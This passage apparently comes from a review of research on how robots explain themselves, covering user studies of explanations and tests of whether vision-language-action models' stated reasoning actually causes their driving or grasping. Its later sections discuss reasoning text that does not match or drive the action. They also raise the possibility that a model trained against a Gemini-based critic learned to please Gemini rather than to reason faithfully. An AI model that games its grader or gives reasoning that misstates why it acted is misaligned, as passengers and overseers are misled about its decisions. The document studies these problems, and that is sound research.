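A person who asks a robot "Why didn't you bring it?" usually doesn't know whether the planner, the navigation or the speech software was responsible. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) address this by giving each part of a robot its own explainer and adding a selector that chooses which one should answer. They built the system for TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, which they used as a home assistant.

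The five explainers work differently. The one for asking people for help adapts the causal method for behaviour trees to a skill with a different structure. Its answers follow the pattern "this happened because *X* was *x*; if *X* had been *x*′, that would have happened instead", and a language model makes them sound natural. Language models also explain the robot's plans and its navigation logs. The speech explainer has a fixed sentence for the one fault it covers, and the explainer for pizza recipe choices finds the ingredient that mattered most.

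The selector first checks whether the plan was invalid or one of the robot's skills failed. If so, it sends the question to the explainer for that part. Otherwise, a language model chooses an explainer based on the wording of the question.

To test HEXAR, the researchers created 20 situations, such as an obstacle in the robot's way or a person who refuses to help. They ran each with three different instructions and asked three questions about each run, which gave 180 answers. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that received all the same information, and with a version of HEXAR that consulted all five explainers and merged their answers.

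| | HEXAR | All five explainers | One language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the root cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| Included something false | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Gave the root cause and nothing false | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| Average time | 1.7 s | 10.1 s | 7.9 s |

Answers that combined the output of every explainer usually included the cause but added mistakes. In one case, the robot couldn't move because it was plugged into its charger, and HEXAR correctly gave this reason. The combined answer gave it too, but also wrongly said that the robot's plan should have included a trip to the kitchen. For someone trying to fix the problem, being told about a false fault could be worse than getting a vaguer answer.

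The selector chose the right explainer 179 times out of 180, which is less surprising given that one skill had visibly failed in many of the situations. The advantage over a single language model was clearest for asking people for help, the skill with the causal model. The single model did about as well on simpler skills and on skills whose explainers were also language models.

Three of the researchers judged the answers without knowing which system had produced them, and they almost always agreed. But no one outside the team used the explanations, so the experiment measured whether the answers were right, not whether they helped anyone. Also, none of the 20 situations included a sensor reporting an obstacle that wasn't there. An explainer that relies on the navigation logs would probably repeat that error, as model reconciliation does with the nurse.

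### Trusting a robot and repairing one

Researchers had been testing robots' explanations on people for some years before HEXAR. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) taught a robot to open medicine bottles from human demonstrations. One part of its software learned from the forces a person's hand applied, and another learned a "grammar" of the task, meaning which steps can follow which. The robot performed best when it used both.

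The researchers could show observers either part of the robot's software, as a sequence of steps or as a picture of the forces. One of their two measures of trust, quoted in Cosmos' *How can we trust AI if we don't know what it's thinking?*, asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how far they trusted or believed that the robot could open a medicine bottle. This rating concerns the robot's ability, not how it decides when to twist. Detailed displays of the robot's decisions as it worked raised trust more than a written summary did. But the explanations that raised trust most did not correspond to the parts of the software that contributed most to the robot's performance. A designer who chose explanations by their effect on trust could therefore show people the less important causes.

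In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) studied whether an explanation helps an ordinary user get a robot working again. An earlier version, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), tested people without expertise on a robot that picks things up and puts them somewhere else. It measured how accurately they understood the fault and whether they chose the right remedy.

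Some explanations described only the failed action, while others added context. In an invented example, the first kind would be "The robot couldn't pick up the cup," and the second would add "because the cup was out of reach." Explanations with context led people to choose significantly better remedies than action-only explanations or the baseline did.

Asking people to suggest a remedy is a better test of interpretability than a trust rating, because the right remedy depends on the cause. But a good score may show only that the explanation nearly gave them the answer. Someone told that the cup is out of reach can suggest moving it closer with little understanding of the robot.

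### What passengers ask a self-driving car

Passengers can rarely repair anything, and their questions are more varied. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, showed 17 people six half-minute films of driving: two uneventful, two with near misses and two with crashes. People could then question the car in a chat window, not knowing that a researcher was typing the answers. The participants asked more than 300 questions, which the team sorted into five groups.

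| Subject | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing trust after an incident | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
| What the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |
| Checking a guess about what happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| Challenging a decision | 18.5% | "What made you think it was safe to go over the speed limit?" |
| The car's condition and surroundings | 15.5% | "What is the speed limit?" |

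Many of these questions aren't about the cause of a decision. People also seldom asked explicitly why the car had not done something else. They often raised the alternative later, in follow-up questions, and each main question led to three or four of these on average. One participant first asked why the car had moved into the centre lane and, four questions later, whether it could have taken the right lane instead. A system that answers only the first question may never identify the alternative the person had in mind.

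The participants also talked to the car as if it were a single system. Answering many of their questions required combining information from several of the car's parts, which HEXAR's selector, as built for TIAGo, doesn't do.

In a second experiment, 83 people watched six films of crashes and near misses. One group saw only the films, another also read a written account of each incident, a third could ask a language model questions, and a fourth had both the account and the model. After each film, everyone took a multiple-choice quiz about what had happened.

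| | Film only | Written account | Questions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median quiz score | 56.7 | 65.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 |

The written account helped, with or without the chance to ask questions. Asking questions made no significant difference on its own, although the language model was right about 95% of the time when people asked about the incident. The problem was that only 42% of the questions in that group concerned the film. People can't ask about a pedestrian they haven't noticed, so giving them a short account unprompted may be more useful than inviting questions.

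The language model did much worse on general questions about self-driving cars, answering 61% correctly in the group that could only ask questions and 48% in the group with both kinds of help. The researchers used a version of GPT-3, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. In a separate quiz about how such cars work, the group with both kinds of help had a median score of 68, against 64 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. All the participants wrongly answered that self-driving cars can't recognise a vehicle stopped in front of them, which the six incidents they had just watched seemed to suggest.

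In fact, people were driving in every film. Molaei and colleagues took the films from a study of ordinary motorists and rewrote experts' notes on them as if the car were speaking. In one exchange, the language model's explanation to a participant was that the car had got too close to the vehicle ahead because its attention was on communication. This was presumably a distracted driver's lapse, presented as the car's. Because the notes supplied both the written accounts and the correct answers, the quiz can show that people learned the contents of the notes, but not that they understood how a self-driving car decides.

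### When a detailed explanation is wrong

A detailed explanation can reveal that the robot has got details wrong. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A transparency paradox?*, with 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator at Oxford. Each person took three rides of about four minutes while the car announced what it saw and why it was acting.

On one ride the announcements were vague. The car called every cyclist, van and motorbike a "vehicle" and every traffic light a "traffic sign", so that mistakes about them would not show. The other two rides had detailed announcements. On one, one announcement out of 22 was wrong, because it described a car as a van. On the other, 12 out of 24 were wrong. For example, the car might say it was moving because the traffic light was switched off, when the light was green.

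| Average | Vague | Detailed, 1 of 22 wrong | Detailed, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe (out of 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Felt anxious (out of 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wanted to take over (out of 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Pressed a button to report confusion, anxiety or feeling unsafe | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

People felt about equally safe with vague announcements and with detailed ones that were nearly always right, although Omeiza and colleagues had expected the vague ones to make people feel safer. When half of the details were wrong, people became significantly more anxious than on either of the other rides.

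Whether that anxiety is a bad outcome depends on how accurately the car perceives its surroundings. If it really mistakes pedestrians for cyclists half the time, the passenger has good reason to worry. One participant said of the ride with vague explanations that "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings", a false conclusion encouraged by the vague wording.

In this experiment, though, the researchers added the mistakes by editing the announcements, so they had no effect on the driving. The car obeyed traffic rules and avoided collisions throughout. A passenger who took the announcements as reports of how the car made its decisions would have been misled. The study measured how passengers felt and where they looked, but not whether they took the announcements this way.

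### Telling a teacher what the robot hasn't learned

Some explanations help a person change what the robot will do next. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee by moving the arm through the task. The teacher keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the teacher doesn't care about the laptop or cares but was too busy with the cup to show it.

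The method assumes that the probability of a demonstrated path is

*P*(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path)).

Here φᵢ measures one feature of the path (such as its distance from the laptop), θᵢ is how much that feature matters to the teacher, and βᵢ is how consistently the teacher attended to it. If βᵢ is zero, the feature drops out of the formula, so every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well. More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help determine θᵢ.

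The robot therefore measures how much each feature varies. If the cup's tilt stays within a couple of degrees while its distance from the laptop ranges from 10 to 60 centimetres, the teacher probably neglected the distance. The robot compares the variation with simulations in which a demonstrator does or doesn't attend to the feature. It then says it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

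In a test with a real robot arm, twelve people demonstrated how to move a mug. They knew from the start that the robot should keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. The robot named the feature it was uncertain about before one set of demonstrations, showed how it would currently do the task before another, and gave no guidance before a third. The researchers chose the feature in advance, so the robot always named the right one.

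Demonstrations given after the explanation improved what the robot learned by an average of 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst path to the best. Those given after the robot's own attempt made it worse by 0.016, and those given without guidance made it worse by 0.018. The explanation condition differed significantly from the other two in statistical tests.

However, after naming a feature, the robot also gave more weight to what the new demonstrations showed about that feature. When the researchers used this weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. When they left it out, even the demonstrations that followed an explanation made the result worse, by 0.017. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving more weight to the feature the teacher was trying to show. This is still a benefit of the explanation, because without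 it the robot would have had to infer which feature that was.

There is also some evidence that the teachers understood the problem better with explanations. After hearing the explanation, they overwhelmingly reported emphasising the feature that the robot had named, whereas they often emphasised the wrong one after watching the robot's attempt. But they didn't find the task significantly less demanding with explanations. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred to see the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance. One of those who liked watching the robot said that it made flaws in the path easier to spot. Merker and colleagues did not test giving teachers both the explanation and the attempt, which might suit more people.

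### Explanations for people who can't see the robot's surroundings

Someone who follows a robot guide dog can't look for the chair that made it turn. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) fitted a four-legged robot with a harness handle and a speaker. Every few seconds, a language model turned information from the robot's software into a spoken comment of at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right".

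Twelve people followed the robot along a hallway six times each. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. The researchers compared three versions:

- One used only the obstacles the robot had detected, and produced a comment every three seconds.
- Another added the robot's planned route, at the same rate.
- The last also used the route, but drew on more camera images and produced a comment every two seconds.

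On a five-point scale, satisfaction with the explanations averaged 3.30 for the version without the route, 3.74 for the slower version with it and 3.26 for the faster one. After correction for multiple tests, the slower version scored significantly higher than the faster one (*p* = 0.038), but not significantly higher than the version without the route. Trust was higher with the slower version (3.81) than with the faster one (3.49), but this difference was not significant after correction (*p* = 0.063). Several differences on individual questions, including whether the robot was dependable and whether it gave appropriate information, were also not significant after correction.

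Satisfaction and trust were strongly correlated (0.95). Young and colleagues take this to mean that better explanations are critical for trust, but it could equally mean that people who enjoyed the walk gave high marks to everything. Every version included explanations, so the study can't show whether they are better than no explanations. It also didn't test what people understood.

The comments also may not give the actual cause of a turn. The language model received a list of obstacles and the planned route, but no record of why the planner had chosen that route, so any link it made between a chair and a turn was a reasonable guess. Sometimes the robot announced turns that weren't there, and some participants had minor collisions with walls or support beams that its software didn't detect. Yet both of the blind or visually impaired participants said they trusted the comments partly because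 the comments sounded definite. One remarked that the robot "wasn't guessing". For people who can't check what the robot tells them, comments that express uncertainty might be safer, even if they like them less.

These two participants did not report being overwhelmed by the faster comments, which some sighted participants found excessive. Two people are too few to establish a difference, but one would make sense, because a sighted person wearing an eye mask for an hour may want less information than someone who needs it to find their way.

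### Who benefits, and from what

Explanations helped most clearly when they gave people one fact they lacked and could act on, such as why a robot couldn't pick something up or which feature it hadn't learned. In these cases researchers could check what people did next. Passengers also learned facts from a written account, but these studies provide little evidence that explanations help people predict what a robot would do in a situation the explanation didn't cover.

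Effects on trust are easier to find, but they may not last. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) measured trust partly by giving people another task while they supervised a robot. Explanations affected trust at first, but after several trials, people who had received them trusted the robot as much as those who hadn't. People's survey answers did not reflect how their trust had changed. That is a problem for studies such as the one on the robot guide dog, which relied on survey answers given after short walks.

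*Influence of Different Explanation Types on Robot-Related Human Factors* (2024) found that people gave high ratings to explanations of a robot's route that mentioned constraints on the route, while apologies did poorly on every measure. Mentioning a constraint, such as a doorway that is too narrow, at least gives the listener some information about the cause.

Recent research has tended to test either the explanations or the people. The HEXAR experiment checked explanations against known faults but had no users. The experiments with passengers did have users, but the car made no real decision for them to understand. Researchers could combine the two by letting people hear HEXAR's answers and then asking what would have to change for the robot to succeed. The faults should include a dirty sensor like the hospital robot's.

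## When a robot reasons in words, do the words give the cause of its action?

HEXAR answers questions using a robot's plans, logs and list of skills. A robot that runs on a vision-language-action model may have none of these, because one network turns its camera images and instructions into movements. Some of these networks generate a few sentences of reasoning before they produce a movement. The movement may have a cause other than the one those sentences give, though a user could easily take them for an explanation.

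### How the models work

Engineers start with a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text that can answer questions about a photograph. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe two ways to make it control a robot. Engineers can reuse part of the model's vocabulary so that certain symbols stand for small movements, or attach a second network, called an action expert. In the model π0.5, the vision-language part has about 3 billion weights and the action expert has 300 million.

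The action expert starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a short sequence of movements. During training, a program mixes random numbers *x*₀ with a movement *x*₁ that someone has demonstrated:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *x*₀ + *t* *x*₁,

where *t* is between 0 and 1. The action expert receives this mixture, along with what the vision-language part has extracted from the images and the instruction. It learns to predict *x*₁ − *x*₀, the direction from the random numbers to the demonstrated movement. As in the planner that CW-Net modified, the numbers along the way have no names.

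By 2026, such models were good at tasks they had been trained on. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports success rates above 90% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts at seven tasks. In *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), the most accurate driving model tested predicted paths for the next three seconds that were on average 0.68 metres from the one a human driver took. Unfamiliar layouts were harder. Grant and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark on which π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time when objects were moved slightly.

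Models that reason in words generate text before they act. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on an approach in which the model restates the task, makes a plan, identifies the current subtask, names the next movement and lists the visible objects before producing an action. Developers add this text partly because it improves performance and partly because they hope it will make robots interpretable. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a system whose users can correct the reasoning in ordinary language.

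The original method took about five seconds per step in simulation because it generated so much text. Duan and colleagues cut this to 0.7 seconds by letting the robot act on earlier reasoning while it generates new text in the background. The words on a screen may therefore describe a moment that has already passed.

### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning text *functional* if it improves the robot's decisions and *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced them. Text can improve a decision without showing how the robot reached it.

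In one example, a car meets a fallen tree. The car's reasoning is that the tree blocks its lane and the next lane is clear, so it should change lanes. If this reasoning is faithful, the car would have driven straight on if the tree had not been there.

They also state a formal test. Let *o* be what the robot observes, *a* its action, and *z*₁, …, *z*_K the steps of its reasoning. Their own driving model has three steps: a description of the scene, a justification, and a manoeuvre such as "turn right". A researcher overwrites step *k* with different text, *z*′ₖ, and lets the model generate the steps after it. The reasoning passes if

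*p*(*a* | do(*z*ₖ = *z*′ₖ), *o*, earlier steps) = E[*p*(*a* | *z*_K)],

where E is an average over the later steps that could follow from *z*′ₖ. The "do" means that the researcher sets the step by hand. The left-hand side describes what the robot does after the edit, with the images still available to it. The right-hand side describes what it would do if only the edited text mattered. If the two are equal, the images have no other route to the action.

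Suppose the hospital robot ran on such a model and generated "There is a trolley in the short corridor. The corridor is blocked. Take the long corridor." A researcher changes the middle sentence to "The corridor is clear." The last sentence should then become "Take the short corridor", and the robot should go that way even though its camera still shows the trolley. If it takes the long corridor anyway, the image has influenced the action without going through the text.

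Taken literally, the test is too strict for a useful robot. The words "turn right" don't describe the shape of the kerb, so a car needs its cameras to steer round the corner. The car would still meet Miller's definition if the text determined which manoeuvre it chose and the images supplied the details. Even perfectly faithful text can repeat a sensor's mistake.

Developers more often check only that the text and the action are consistent. Foutter and colleagues show that consistency is necessary for faithfulness, assuming that each step follows from the meaning of the one before. If the text reads "turn right" and the car turns left, something other than the text must have influenced the car.

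But consistency is not enough to show that the words cause the action. A red light could make the network generate "stop for the red light" and also, by a separate route, make it brake. The words and the braking would match every time, but the network would still brake without the words. In Halpern and Pearl's terms, the light, not the sentence, would be a cause of the braking.

### Training a car to be consistent

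Foutter and colleagues first looked at whether reasoning improves when driving does. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, an NVIDIA driving model, on 200 scenes. One had learned from annotated demonstrations, and the other had also gone through reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts really differed and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the expert driver's.

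The car's sideways position improved most reliably when its text also improved. But paths often improved even when the text stayed the same or got worse. The details are uncertain because there was a single annotator and the 200 scenes were divided among several categories. The comparison also shows only whether text and driving improve together, not whether one causes the other.

The researchers then trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to check five links in a driving model's reasoning. It checks whether the description fits the images, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the manoeuvre follows from the justification, and whether the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the training examples. In a check on 100 pieces of reasoning, its labels matched those of the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases,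 depending on the link.

The driving model then practised on about 100,000 scenes. Apart from a term for correct formatting, its reward was

reward = −(path error) + Σ log *c*(*u*, *v*),

where *c*(*u*, *v*) is the critic's estimate of the probability that *u* and *v* are consistent. A link with a probability of 0.9 costs the model about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3, so a clear contradiction is expensive.

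The training scenes came from the United States. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, where Gemini again judged consistency.

| Training | Path error | Reasoning consistent overall |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% |

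Pinocchio produced the most consistent reasoning, and its paths were only slightly less accurate. However, Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and scored the final test, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini scores highly. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that even a fully consistent model could still choose its actions without using the text.

For a harder test, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to paint hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model reacted to the hazard in both its text and its path, with the two matching, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, the best of the other models. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes against three. The Pinocchio-trained model's path responded appropriately in 31.8% of scenes and its text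 in only 18.2%, so the car often reacted to a hazard that its reasoning didn't properly address.

### Right plan, wrong movement

A robot arm can also fail to do what its text describes. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a model that alternates between generating a plan and moving. On tasks it had trained for, all its plans were correct, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry them out. In one example, the plan was to pick up a tin of soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese.

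Wu and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness, but Foutter and colleagues mean something slightly different by the term. An arm that reaches for the soup and knocks it over may still have been following its text. If it picks up the cream cheese instead, there is more reason to doubt that the text controlled its action.

The proposed remedy is to generate up to ten possible sequences of movements and simulate each one. A separate vision-language model compares each predicted result with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes. This brought the success rate to between 94% and 97% on the trained tasks. With a new background and camera angle, the rate was only 45%, still more than 17 percentage points above the next-best method.

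The check also gives the text a larger part in causing the action, because a different sequence would pass if the plan were different. These experiments took place in simulation, where the researchers could try every sequence before choosing one. A real robot would need a model of its surroundings good enough to predict what each sequence would do.

### Cutting and editing the text

Duan and colleagues measured how much the action depends on the reasoning by interrupting it. If *A* is the action after all the reasoning and *A*ᵢ is the action after only the first *i* steps, their score is

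AFᵢ = ‖*A*ᵢ − *A*‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers that make up the two actions. A large score means that the missing steps mattered. The score was notably low when the model generated no reasoning at all, so its action was then fairly close to the one it would have taken after reasoning. Duan and colleagues suggest that this is because they had built it from a model that acted without reasoning.

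A high score would not prove that the meaning of the text mattered, because an interrupted text is an unusual input and could disturb the network regardless of which words were missing.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, dealt with this problem by comparing changes of meaning with changes of wording. They took a driving model's own reasoning, edited it, and had the model produce a new path from the same images. One edit changed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Another reworded the text without changing its meaning. With *D* as the average distance between two paths,

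effect = *D*(path after the edit, original path) − *D*(path after rewording, original path).

In Alpamayo-1.5, blanking out the cameras moved the path by 3.28. Changing the decision in the text moved it by 0.64, about 19% as much, which was the largest effect of any change of meaning in the four models tested.

In a separate analysis of unedited reasoning, they counted how often the path ended on the side the text had named. The table gives both results for the three models they tested on the same collection of drives. Each effect is shown as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras.

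| Model | Deleting the reasoning | Changing the decision | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, but deleting the text changed the path more than reversing its meaning did. This resembles the red-light case, where the words predict the action well but do little to cause it. In a fourth model, ORION, changing the stated decision had no more effect than rewording it.

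Alpamayo-1.5 has the opposite problem. Changing its text moved its path the most, but the path ended on the stated side less than half the time. The measure may account for part of this mismatch, because a car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it was pointing. But a sentence that affects the car in some way other than its plain meaning doesn't explain much to a passenger.

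Manalu and colleagues also removed objects from the images. If a model's reasoning mentioned a stopped truck, they erased the truck and ran the model again. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the missing object, which suggests that the text responds to what the cameras show. But the path didn't always follow the new reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text switched from nudging right to nudging left while its path stayed about the same.

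Chembu and colleagues also tried contradictory reasoning on Alpamayo-1.5, and its path didn't change. They used only one scene, so Manalu and colleagues' result, from hundreds of driving events, is much stronger evidence. Across 13 models, Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.1) between how well a model answered questions about causes in a scene and how accurately it predicted the car's path. This suggests that talking about driving is a separate skill from driving, but it doesn't test whether a model's own reasoning caused its path.

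### When the text matters

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found that text had a much larger effect. They gave a simulated robot arm an instruction that named the wrong object, which greatly reduced its success. They then replaced its reasoning with the text it generates when the instruction is right. This recovered 47.8 percentage points, a little over half of the lost success, but left the robot 38.0 points below its normal level.

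This result is compatible with the weak effects in cars. Trinh and colleagues chose ten tasks that all take place in the same scene, so the camera image can't show whether the robot should turn on the stove or move a bowl. When the instruction was wrong, the right task appeared only in the reasoning. In driving, the images already show the bend in the road and the car in front, so the reasoning often repeats what the network can get from the cameras.

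How much a car's text should influence its driving also affects safety. If the text reads "the road is clear" but the cameras show a pedestrian, passengers would want the car to brake. A car built to follow its text regardless of what its cameras showed would be easier to interpret but more dangerous. Conditional wording, such as "drive on unless someone steps out", might avoid some of this conflict by letting the car respond to what its cameras show.

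A single score for how much a robot's text controls its actions could therefore be misleading, because the same model may use its text to choose an object but not to steer around one. Researchers need to test the kind of decision the user will ask about.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also set the text aside and look for causes in the network itself. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, start from the fact that some layers compute a weighted sum:

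output = Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *w*ᵢ.

Here *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly neuron *i* responds to the input *x*, and *w*ᵢ is a fixed pattern that the neuron adds to the output. Each pattern makes some words more likely, so researchers can list those words and guess what the neuron represents. Häon and colleagues chose neurons whose words were about speed and held their responses at a fixed value. Across ten simulated tasks, the arm's movements were on average 27.73% larger with the "fast" neurons switched on than with the "slow" ones. They also tried the method on a real arm.

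This shows that the neurons can affect movement, but not that they caused any particular movement when nobody was interfering. To explain why an arm moved quickly yesterday, an engineer would have to replay that moment with the neurons turned down.

Grant and colleagues replaced much more of the network's activity at once. They recorded the action expert's activity while a robot did task A. Then they put the robot in front of a different scene, told it to do task B, and overwrote the action expert's activity with the recording at every step. If the recording contained something like "pick up the cup", the robot might look for a cup in the new scene. If it contained positions, the robot would repeat its earlier movements.

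To score each step, they compared the action with what the robot had done in each task:

Δ = similarity to its action in A − similarity to its action in B.

They ignored near-ties, where Δ was between −0.05 and 0.05, and counted how often Δ was positive. Across 1,968 runs of π0.5, Δ was positive 99.6% of the time, and the robot completed task B in only 2.6% of runs. Random changes of the same size did not push the robot towards task A. In two other models, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, Δ was positive 52.1% and 57.0% of the time, close to an even split.

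On a real arm, activity recorded during one task made the robot perform that task in all 26 attempts, despite an instruction to do something else. With the two tasks swapped, this worked in 18 of 26 attempts. Without the recording, the robot never did the wrong task. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the old position all 50 times and closed on empty air or picked up whatever was there.

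The experiment by Grant and colleagues shows that by the late layers, the network represents where to move more than what to pick up. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that these models replay movements tied to fixed positions. They overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer action expert with the recording, which came close to replacing the movement itself. Without the recording, the robot went to the displaced object, so its normal calculation must use the images.

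They also tested π0.5 with altered instructions. When the scene largely showed what to do, removing the instruction lowered the model's success rate from 91.0% to 31.6%. When the scene allowed several tasks, removing it lowered the rate from 92.6% to 5.8%. The instruction therefore mattered most when the images left the task open, as in Trinh and colleagues' experiment. But when the researchers told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 attempts, slightly more often than when they asked for it normally.

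A simple classifier could identify the type of instruction the robot had received with more than 99% accuracy, using activity in the late layers of each model that takes instructions. Information can therefore be present in a network without affecting what the robot does, so an engineer who finds "do not" in the activity still has to test whether it affects the robot's action.

Wulff and Cangelosi found a similar pattern in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both reacted strongly to an empty instruction or a reversed direction, such as "left" for "right", but comparatively little when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene. Swapping activity layer by layer is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects with a faster approximation. They found that the estimates closely matched the real effects for GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09). Specialists can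 therefore also be wrong about the cause if they don't check their estimates by actually swapping the activity.

### Who understands the decision?

The observer in these internal studies is a specialist who can record a network's activity, change it and run the robot again. An engineer at a robot company might use such methods to find out why an arm keeps reaching for an empty spot, but a nurse beside the hospital robot can't. An investigator could use an engineer's findings, but only if the robot kept enough data to replay the decision.

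The reasoning text is the part a nurse or a passenger would see, but none of these studies tested whether it helps users understand a robot. People took part mainly as annotators, judging whether reasoning was consistent or whether an edited image looked real. Grant and colleagues published a website where people can explore the features they found and watch more than 10,000 videos, but didn't test what visitors learn from it.

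Such a test would be fairly easy to build from the existing experiments. Passengers could read a car's reasoning about a stopped truck and predict what the car would do without the truck. Researchers could then compare these predictions with the model's actual response to Manalu and colleagues' edited images. For comparison, one group should see no reasoning and another should see reasoning from a different scene. The researchers should also record how confident people are, because of the illusion of understanding. A passenger who trusted Alpamayo-1.5's stated direction could be very confident and still predict no better than chance.
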